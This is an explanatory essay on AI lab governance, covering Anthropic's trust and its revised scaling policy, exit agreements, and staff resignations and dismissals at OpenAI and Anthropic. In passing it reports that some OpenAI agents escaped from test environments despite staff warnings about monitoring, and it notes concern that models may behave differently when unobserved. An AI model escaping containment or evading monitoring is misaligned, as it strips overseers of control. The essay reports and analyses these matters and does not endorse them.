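NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts in that vote, they could do so without anyone else's support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers.

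Employees would have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. That would average almost $44 million each, or no more than about $17 million if the total includes the founders' holdings. OpenAI's staff had less money at stake in 2023, yet nearly all of them threatened to leave.

Anthropic says the structure protects its mission from investors who want quick returns. It probably does, since ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, objects in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that the structure keeps power with seven people and gives the public no way to hold them to account through shareholders. It protects the mission much less if the founders, who left OpenAI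 because they had stopped trusting its leaders, change their own minds.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's other attempt to bind itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains how it worked. The company defined levels of dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment. It also appointed an officer to oversee the policy. Other labs adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

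Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* contrasts the old binary trigger with the new, more flexible approach and quotes a board member who didn't want the company to bind itself in advance. Anthropic would now consider a delay in narrower circumstances, and only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts.

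Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's fuller argument that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that it had hoped the industry would agree on the risks by then, but the industry had not.

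This is the argument Anthropic's founders made for starting a company, so it is odd that they made the pledge in 2023, when they knew they had competitors. They probably meant it partly as an example for others to follow. If so, it made sense to reconsider when the others didn't follow. But a promise to stop matters most to the public when a competitor is close behind, because a company with a large lead can pause anyway without falling behind. The new version drops the promise when a competitor is close, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

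Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does add requirements to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with a procedure for outside review. Anthropic (2026) presents these as ways to make its decisions more transparent. An externally reviewed risk report may tell the public more than the old pledge to pause, which no account describes anyone invoking. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026, when that pledge was no longer in force. A lab can pause without having pledged to, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to if it doesn't.

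Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, put the change on a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. He also criticised a second, weaker document, which the company had written to comply with new laws, because it contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Amodei replied at length, defending both changes as necessary for flexibility and arguing that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to raise standards across the industry. He admitted that the company had handled some other matters on Calvin's list badly.

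Farrow and Marantz note that Anthropic weakened the pledge in the same month it secured $30 billion in new funding. Jack Clark, one of its founders, has said that capital markets push companies to go faster. The timing suggests that investors may have influenced the change, but the reporters don't show that any investor asked for it.

Independent reporting on how Anthropic made these decisions seems very scarce. The trust's history comes largely from the company's own posts, its lawyer, its spokespeople and its prospectus, and the case for the new policy comes largely from its executives. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot, which cites TIME, and this is the most specific fact available about how the decision was made. Nobody appears to have published minutes, dissenting memos or interviews with trustees who had doubts, so it is unclear whether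 the safety staff supported the change, or whether anyone argued for keeping the pledge and lost. The leaks from OpenAI followed a bitter fight. The absence of similar leaks from Anthropic could mean that its leaders agree with one another or that people there are better at keeping quiet.

### Money, staff and outside enforcement

Writers on the labs often conclude that structures meant to bind a lab to its mission give way to money and staff loyalty. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz that Altman sets up structures that constrain him on paper, then removes them when they would take effect. The three cases support the point about money fairly well, though the financial pressure was different in each. DeepMind depended on its owner's budget, OpenAI's employees stood to lose a payout, and Anthropic didn't want to fall behind competitors.

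The part about staff loyalty applies only to OpenAI, and even there employees have also stopped their leaders from doing something reckless. In about 2017, OpenAI executives discussed having world powers, including China and Russia, compete to fund the company. Clark, then its policy director, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma in which not paying would feel dangerous to a country. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, its policy and ethics adviser, thought Altman cared more about the risk of losing staff than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI to governments, and OpenAI says the discussions were only about ways to encourage cooperation. Employees who can leave together can evidently use that power to protect a mission or to undermine it, depending on what they want and perhaps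 on how many shares they hold.

Anthropic gave the clearest example of a lab keeping to a rule despite serious consequences, in the same week that it dropped its pledge. Its policies barred customers from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until that Friday to abandon those limits. Amodei refused, and the Pentagon put Anthropic on a blacklist normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI took on the military work instead.

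Other labs had already agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, so Anthropic could have argued that refusing would achieve nothing. It rejected that reasoning about weapons, although it accepted it about pausing. One difference is that the weapons rule was specific, and everyone would have seen Anthropic break it. Another is that refusing risked one customer and the company's reputation in Washington, while Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier during a long pause.

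In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gave more examples. Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, so that companies could fix weaknesses in their software first. He thinks this delay used up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists, and competitors use this against Anthropic when selling to them. Thezvi agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic commercially but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

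These cases are good counter-examples to the idea that companies always put money first. They are weaker evidence that the structures work, because the leaders seem to have made each choice themselves, and no account describes the trust making them do it. The structures are meant to protect the mission when leaders choose wrongly, so cases where leaders chose well are little evidence that they would.

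The best evidence that a structure can bind a lab's leaders comes from OpenAI after 2023. In December 2024 its leaders proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Those officials had authority over the charity's assets and no financial stake in the company. They let a revised plan go ahead that October on conditions, including a safety committee with the power to stop a release.

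They still got much of what they wanted. The nonprofit now owns 26 per cent of the company, and all of its directors except Zico Kolter also sit on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the safety committee. Nobody has reported whether that committee had any part in OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The possibility of outside scrutiny seems to have mattered at OpenAI even earlier. When OpenAI first created a for-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. After a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt further investigation, the minutes recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that several employees remember him abstaining.

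Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general protects its mission in the same way. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors are balancing profit and purpose badly, but Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told HeadTopics that people disagree about what socially responsible AI means. Delaware requires the company to report to shareholders on its mission only every other year and doesn't require it to make those reports public.

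## Resignations, dismissals and agreements not to speak

Much of what outsiders know about the labs comes from people who have left them. Current employees have signed confidentiality agreements, usually own shares and can lose their jobs for talking, so a reporter trying to reconstruct a meeting often looks for someone who was there and has since resigned. Former employees are not typical of the staff, and they can't speak completely freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it threaten the shares of former employees who criticised it.

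### The split of 2020

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with nearly a dozen colleagues, and the usual explanation is concern about safety. Roose's 2023 article on Anthropic says they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Fortune (2026) also cites Altman's leadership style as a reason.

In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, Hagey accepts the safety explanation but also describes years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, had Brockman and Sutskever list what each employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. When Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two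 men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

The next fight was over the language models that became GPT. Amodei, then research director, did not want Brockman working on them. Daniela, who was leading the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Some grievances were smaller. In 2018, for example, Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to discover that the slide was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

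Early in 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. He said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. According to Hagey, Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that distinguished market companies, such as OpenAI, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mixture was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

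The personal and safety explanations overlap a good deal. To someone who expects AGI to be dangerous, who runs the lab and whether that person keeps promises are safety issues. The earlier dispute over Microsoft's power to block a merger was about both a safety clause and Altman's honesty, but the Obama slide had nothing to do with safety.

The two explanations do conflict on whether Amodei would have stayed if he had been given more power. His conditions suggest that he might have, so OpenAI's commercial direction may not have been decisive for him. But a feud between Amodei and Brockman doesn't explain why so many others also quit, most of whom play no part in the quarrels Hagey describes. Some probably left out of loyalty to Amodei and some because they agreed with his memo.

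Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, but doesn't say who described which scene. Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so it benefits if the founders left on principle, while OpenAI looks better if they left over status. The Amodeis used the harshest language, calling Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Hao's book. Nolan (2025) repeats those words in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* and notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

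### What a leaver may say

Several kinds of agreement affect what former employees say, and reports sometimes confuse them.

| Restriction | What it limits | Where it is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Disclosing unpublished research, internal documents and similar secrets | Ordinary throughout the industry |
| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company, even with facts that are already public | OpenAI until May 2024; some Anthropic severance agreements until that summer |
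| Control over shares | Nothing directly, but it can make speaking expensive | OpenAI |
| Non-compete | Working for a rival, not speaking | Google DeepMind in London |

The OpenAI agreements became public because of Daniel Kokotajlo. He joined the company in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits and that vested, or became fully earned, after a period of service. Under the documents governing the units, a departing employee who didn't sign a general release within 60 days could lose even vested units. The release contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and the employee was not supposed to reveal that the promise existed.

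Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose units that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that contained the clause and bore Altman's signature. The signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove he lied, since he may have signed without reading closely.

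Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Duties of confidentiality stayed in force, so former employees could now criticise OpenAI but might still not be free to publish internal documents that supported their criticism.

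OpenAI also kept some control over when people could sell their shares, which don't trade on a stock exchange and which staff sell mainly through events the company organises. The pseudonymous essayist gwern, a severe critic of OpenAI's management, writes that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still permanently bar former employees from selling their vested equity and had not disavowed that power. A power like this can keep people quiet even if the company never uses it, because someone with most of their savings in OpenAI shares has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

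Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had also routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said that this conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic was removing the terms, and that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had.

The documented restriction at Google DeepMind is on where people work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some London staff had non-compete clauses of up to a year, during which the company kept paying them. Google said it used such clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. The clauses don't stop anyone from criticising the company, but researchers may be reluctant to do so while it is still paying them. Few former staff speak out, and nobody seems to have published a Google DeepMind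 exit agreement comparable to OpenAI's, so it is unclear whether they are silent because they are content, well paid or bound by terms outsiders haven't seen.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Wainwright, and two had connections to Google DeepMind. Four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

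The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because they mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Employees who report something they consider very dangerous may therefore be unprotected if it is legal.

They asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their shares. It should create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It should let current and former staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after the other channels have failed.

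OpenAI had just conceded most of the first principle. The fourth would be much harder for a company to accept, because each employee would in effect decide when the internal channels had failed. A lab could reasonably worry about letting anyone with a grievance make that judgement. The signatories answered that staff should have to go public only when no adequate process existed, so a lab could avoid most disclosures by building one. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

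### Leike and the departures of 2024

Leike and Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports the reasons Leike posted on X. He wrote that in recent years the company's safety culture had come second to "shiny products". According to Fortune (2025), he also said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. He gave his team's struggle for compute as one example. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he soon had a commercial interest in how the two companies compared, but he made the criticism before announcing the move.

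Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. Six months earlier, he had compiled memos accusing Altman of lying and voted to dismiss him. He may have changed his mind, but a polite farewell is poor evidence of why someone left. He published it four days before Altman promised not to take back vested equity. On their own, the two public statements suggest that the leaders of the Superalignment team disagreed about OpenAI much more than they probably did.

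More researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) lists eight, including Schulman, the co-founder who had worked on WebGPT. Kokotajlo told the magazine that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He said that those who left had given up individually, without coordinating their departures. He made his count from outside the company, and it depended on who he thought worked on AGI safety, which insiders also find difficult to decide.

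In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, opposing its plan to end the nonprofit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, who is on Fortune's list and works at Anthropic, accused Altman in a sworn declaration of lying to staff about how much he had known of the exit agreements. Without OpenAI's 2024 release, the court would probably have heard from fewer of the twelve.

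### The resignations of 2026

Two resignations in February 2026 received a lot of attention together, though they had little in common. In one, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter saying that "the world is in peril" and that he planned to study poetry. Tech Digest's *AI researchers quit, warning that ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his remark that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" and presents it as part of a conflict between values and commerce. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say specifically why he was leaving. He mentioned AI, bioweapons and a wider set of crises. His letter is evidence of unease at Anthropic, but it doesn't identify any decision that caused it.

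Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned that week and gave much more specific reasons. She objected to the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and religious beliefs, and that advertisers could use that record to manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, had resigned over its deal with the Pentagon. She said she respected Altman and was proud of what they had built. Neither woman was warning about human extinction, so writers who describe all these departures as one safety exodus are combining several different disputes.

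Jacob Coxon, by contrast, was warning about that. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then from May 2026 at Anthropic. He worked on making models more capable, not on a safety team. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Anthropic's reputation for safety had helped draw him there. He resigned from Anthropic after four months.

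A researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote on X on 8 September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes the thread at length. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. In a passage reproduced by Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

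Coxon was more hopeful about cooperation than the headlines suggested. He argued that the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more achievable, in a part of the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He was less confident about avoiding a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. Roose and Sun had heard much the same from lab staff, but Coxon was in a better position than either to compare what colleagues said publicly and privately.

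Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He may still own OpenAI shares, but someone leaving as a publicity stunt would normally wait the two months. His early departure is evidence that he is sincere, though it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later and made a different argument in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The Atlantic published on 3 October. The essay is mainly about how the company works from day to day. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current rules for judging dangerous models and overseen the safety reports on 12 major releases. thezvi, who quotes much of the essay, notes that he was lead writer of GPT-6 Astra's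 system card.

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards. He told a radio interviewer in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked well for chatbots. But an agent that acts in the world can do much more harm before anybody corrects it. He thinks the method guarantees some failures, and that the failures grow as models improve.

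He wants labs to work more like airports or nuclear power stations, which have several layers of protection so that a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks such experts would not be enough. Researchers don't yet know how to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching, and he thinks labs would need new science to do this before building much more capable systems.

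The comparison with aviation is useful but slightly awkward for the former OpenAI employee's case. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) points out that industries such as aviation learned their methods from disasters that killed thousands of people, so in a sense they practised iterative deployment too. His argument therefore depends on the claim that a serious AI failure might be irreversible, or at least far larger than a plane crash. People who doubt that will find learning from disasters more acceptable.

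thezvi reproduces an exchange on this point between two other insiders. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, regretted having helped to popularise the idea of iterative deployment. Roon replied that it had been a great success, and that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, people would know this because of iterative deployment. Brundage answered that he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, which speeds up shipping without teaching anyone much, and not to learning from experience. The distinction seems right, and someone with access to OpenAI's records could check how many of its serious incidents involved a known flaw.

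OpenAI replied, in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it makes sure models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had in fact just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company also mentioned more outside evaluation and better monitoring, but didn't answer Robinson's point about expertise from other industries. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his own. The firm may help explain the wide coverage, but most of what he says about his work is specific enough for former colleagues to contradict.

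Two days after the essay, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, under the headline "What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?" 不懂经 (2026), a Chinese commentary account, summarises them in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why Are Top AI Researchers Defecting from Their Own Companies?"). The eight left in different years and for different reasons, including loss of control, military work and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them. In the commentator's reading, they had come to trust the people in charge less. Interviewees complained that leaders listened carefully, promised to change things and then didn't.

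That complaint would explain why people who had accepted the companies' argument for building AGI carefully could later reject the companies. The commentary also says companies may tie vested shares to a promise not to criticise them. Since some of the eight left years ago, this could describe OpenAI's old terms rather than current practice.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, between Coxon's resignation and Robinson's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI didn't name them, but The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita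 Balesni. The three did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak worked on safety and the other two on alignment, and OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. No report has identified the material or the organisation. Korbak had said publicly that he was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits whose staff spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Journal did not report any connection between that role and his dismissal.

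All three had also publicly criticised the race to build more powerful AI. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. Many other OpenAI employees have said similar things and kept their jobs, which makes it less likely that the company dismissed the three simply for their opinions. But a company can also remove a critic by enforcing its confidentiality rules more strictly against that person than against others. To tell whether OpenAI did this, one would need to know how it treated other people who sent material to evaluators without permission.

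In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for an alleged leak. He later said on Patel's podcast that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, and that managers had been angry with him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. In the 2026 case, by contrast, only the company has publicly described what happened.

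Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report, published two days before the dismissals, that before some of OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, staff had told executives they were worried about security and the monitoring of models. If the three researchers had first raised their concerns this way, their case would resemble the one in the fourth principle of the 2024 letter, although that principle concerned publishing information, not passing it privately to an evaluator.

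The law might not have helped them anyway. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with authority to deal with it, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator. Although the labs have promised evaluators more access, an employee who thinks their lab has told an evaluator too little can't safely supply the missing information.

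### Staff who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

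Hubinger and Coxon agree about most of the facts but differ over what one person should do about them. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation wouldn't slow the race by itself, but he hoped to add an insider's voice to the warnings. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him urging the researchers who remained to "call for different conditions", which they can only do as a workforce if enough of them stay.

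Most of the reasons people give for staying concern what they can do from inside. A safety researcher at a lab has access to the newest models and enough computing power to experiment on them. Anyone who resigns might be replaced by someone less careful. An employee may also influence a decision, or be there to raise the alarm at a critical moment.

Critics have answers to each of these arguments. The lab may use safety research mainly to make a better product. Newcomers have little influence over a company's direction. Those who hope to raise the alarm may never see the most sensitive information, or may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late. Someone a lab would hire could often do useful safety work elsewhere. The replacement argument is also weaker for someone whose work is unusually good, because their substitute would presumably advance the models more slowly.

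The record offers some support both for staying at a company and for leaving. OpenAI dropped its idea of having governments compete to fund it partly because employees talked of quitting, a threat only current employees could make. But Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the company was moving too fast for this to be realistic. Staff also warned about security before the agents escaped, and the warnings don't seem to have prevented the escapes. Access to models is probably the strongest reason to stay, though it applies only to people whose research needs the largest ones.

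Money is another possible reason to stay, though staff rarely give it. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times. He may well mean it, but nobody was offering him that exchange. Someone can also stay for the work and find it easier to believe in that work because they own shares.

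Many employees don't face this dilemma. Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox* divides lab staff into those who go to work because they think AI will kill everyone without them and those who go because they are convinced it will save everyone. The second group has no reason to agonise over staying. Alberto describes types without counting people, and plenty of staff must fall between them. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's technical staff generally take safety more seriously than those at other labs, but he has also met some who expect to muddle through because they are better at running things than their rivals. If he is right, Coxon is a bit generous in describing Anthropic as a place where people understand the stakes.

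Some employees who stay also dissent openly. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, lab employees raised concerns about the speed of development in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei titled his own essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that staff and their chief executive had come to describe the problem in similar terms, but they don't show who persuaded whom.

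Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, supported much of Robinson's criticism while still working there. He called it "substantial and correct" that safety engineering from other fields had not become established in AI, and said that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. He described Robinson as sober, productive and not ideological. His support makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as disgruntled, and is more persuasive than another resignation would be, because Achiam had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing with someone who had just embarrassed his employer.

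When current staff dissent publicly, however, they can give opinions and estimates more safely than they can describe a particular meeting or an unpublished test result, and outsiders would need those details to judge whether the opinions are justified. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the three dismissals, which it said were for a breach of confidentiality.

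## How far the accounts can be trusted

Most people who describe the inside of a lab cannot publish their evidence, so readers usually have to judge an account by who gave it and how the writer checked it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made a better test possible, because several people behind the best-known stories testified under oath and anyone can compare their testimony with what journalists had already published.

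### Who talks to reporters

People who leak usually want something. Farrow and Marantz quote an unnamed board member who called Altman "unconstrained by truth" and accused him of an almost sociopathic lack of concern about deceiving people. The board member had observed Altman closely, but also has a stake in how people judge the board's decisions about him. Farrow told WNYC Studios that many other people had used similar words, including "pathological liar". This makes it less likely that the accusation comes from one person's grudge, though some of these people know one another and have had years to discuss him.

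Altman's friends also had motives. In the days after his dismissal, Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb who was helping him, passed criticism of the board to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Ron Conway, an investor, texted Chesky and another adviser to demand a public relations offensive. The directors said almost nothing, so Altman's side had much more influence on the first news reports.

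Leaders and former staff also supply far more of the record than ordinary employees do. Most of the prominent witnesses at the trial were founders, executives or directors, who can be poor judges of what their staff think. In March 2025 Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the staff's reaction to Altman's dismissal astounded Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had expected them to cheer. Sutskever later testified under oath that he had only expected them not to feel strongly either way. Most of the staff threatened to leave within days, so on either account he had badly misjudged colleagues he had worked with for years.

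These accounts rarely include safety researchers who are fairly content, have no quarrel with management and never meet the board. Anthropic's staff surveys do reach such people, but the company wrote the questions.

### Memory and remembered dialogue

Books and magazine articles about the labs contain a lot of dialogue that nobody recorded. One example comes from a 2020 meeting at which Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of working against him. Hagey summarises the shouting match that followed, while Farrow and Marantz print lines from it, in which Altman says "I didn't even say that" and Daniela answers "You just said that." They attribute the exchange to a person briefed on it, which suggests the source heard about it afterwards. Altman told them this was not quite how he remembered it and he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

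In all three versions, Altman made an accusation and the meeting went badly. The quoted wording adds little to that, because a second-hand memory of a shouting match several years ago is unlikely to be as exact as quotation marks suggest.

In a sworn deposition before the trial, in October 2025, Sutskever couldn't remember when a director had asked him to write his memo on Altman, exactly what the director had said, or what post Jason Kwon held at the time. Asked whether he had resigned in May 2024, he said he didn't remember but that it sounded about right. Witnesses have good reason not to guess under oath, so he may have remembered more than he was willing to swear to. Even so, someone at the centre of these events had large gaps in his memory after two years, and a scene that reads smoothly in a book has probably had similar gaps filled in.

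### Several accounts, few witnesses

Agreement among the books and articles is weaker confirmation than it looks, because much of the material about Altman comes from one person, Murati. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. He had also written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo's claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer also came from Murati, and Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check it with Brockman.

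Hao, Hagey, and Farrow and Marantz all report that senior colleagues distrusted Altman, but their accounts rest partly on the same observations, so a reader who counts them as three independent sources will be too confident. Murati may well have been right. She told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared was accurate. The Standard reports that when a lawyer asked her in a video deposition whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" after a long pause.

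The Y Combinator story is better confirmed, because its sources didn't have to rely on Murati for what had happened. Farrow and Marantz interviewed several of the incubator's founders and partners, consulted documents from the time, and concluded that Altman's departure was not entirely mutual. Altman says Y Combinator never fired him, and Paul Graham, who had chosen him to run it, disputes the article's account. The blogger thezvi thinks Graham misdescribes what the article says and so doesn't contradict it.

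Retellings make it even harder to tell the sources apart. In its summary of the New Yorker investigation, Semafor refers to memos compiled by OpenAI staff, "including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei", and then says that some board members saw the documents as proof against Altman. In the original article, the directors received Sutskever's memos. Amodei's papers were a separate collection, and by then he had been running Anthropic for almost three years. Someone who read only the summary would think the board had both sets.

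### Goodwill, contracts and personal ties

A company can stop cooperating with a reporter whose work it dislikes. Hao says OpenAI would not speak to her for three years after her critical profile appeared in 2020. Other reporters presumably noticed, but nobody can measure how many softened their coverage to stay on good terms with a lab, and the reporters themselves might not know whether they did.

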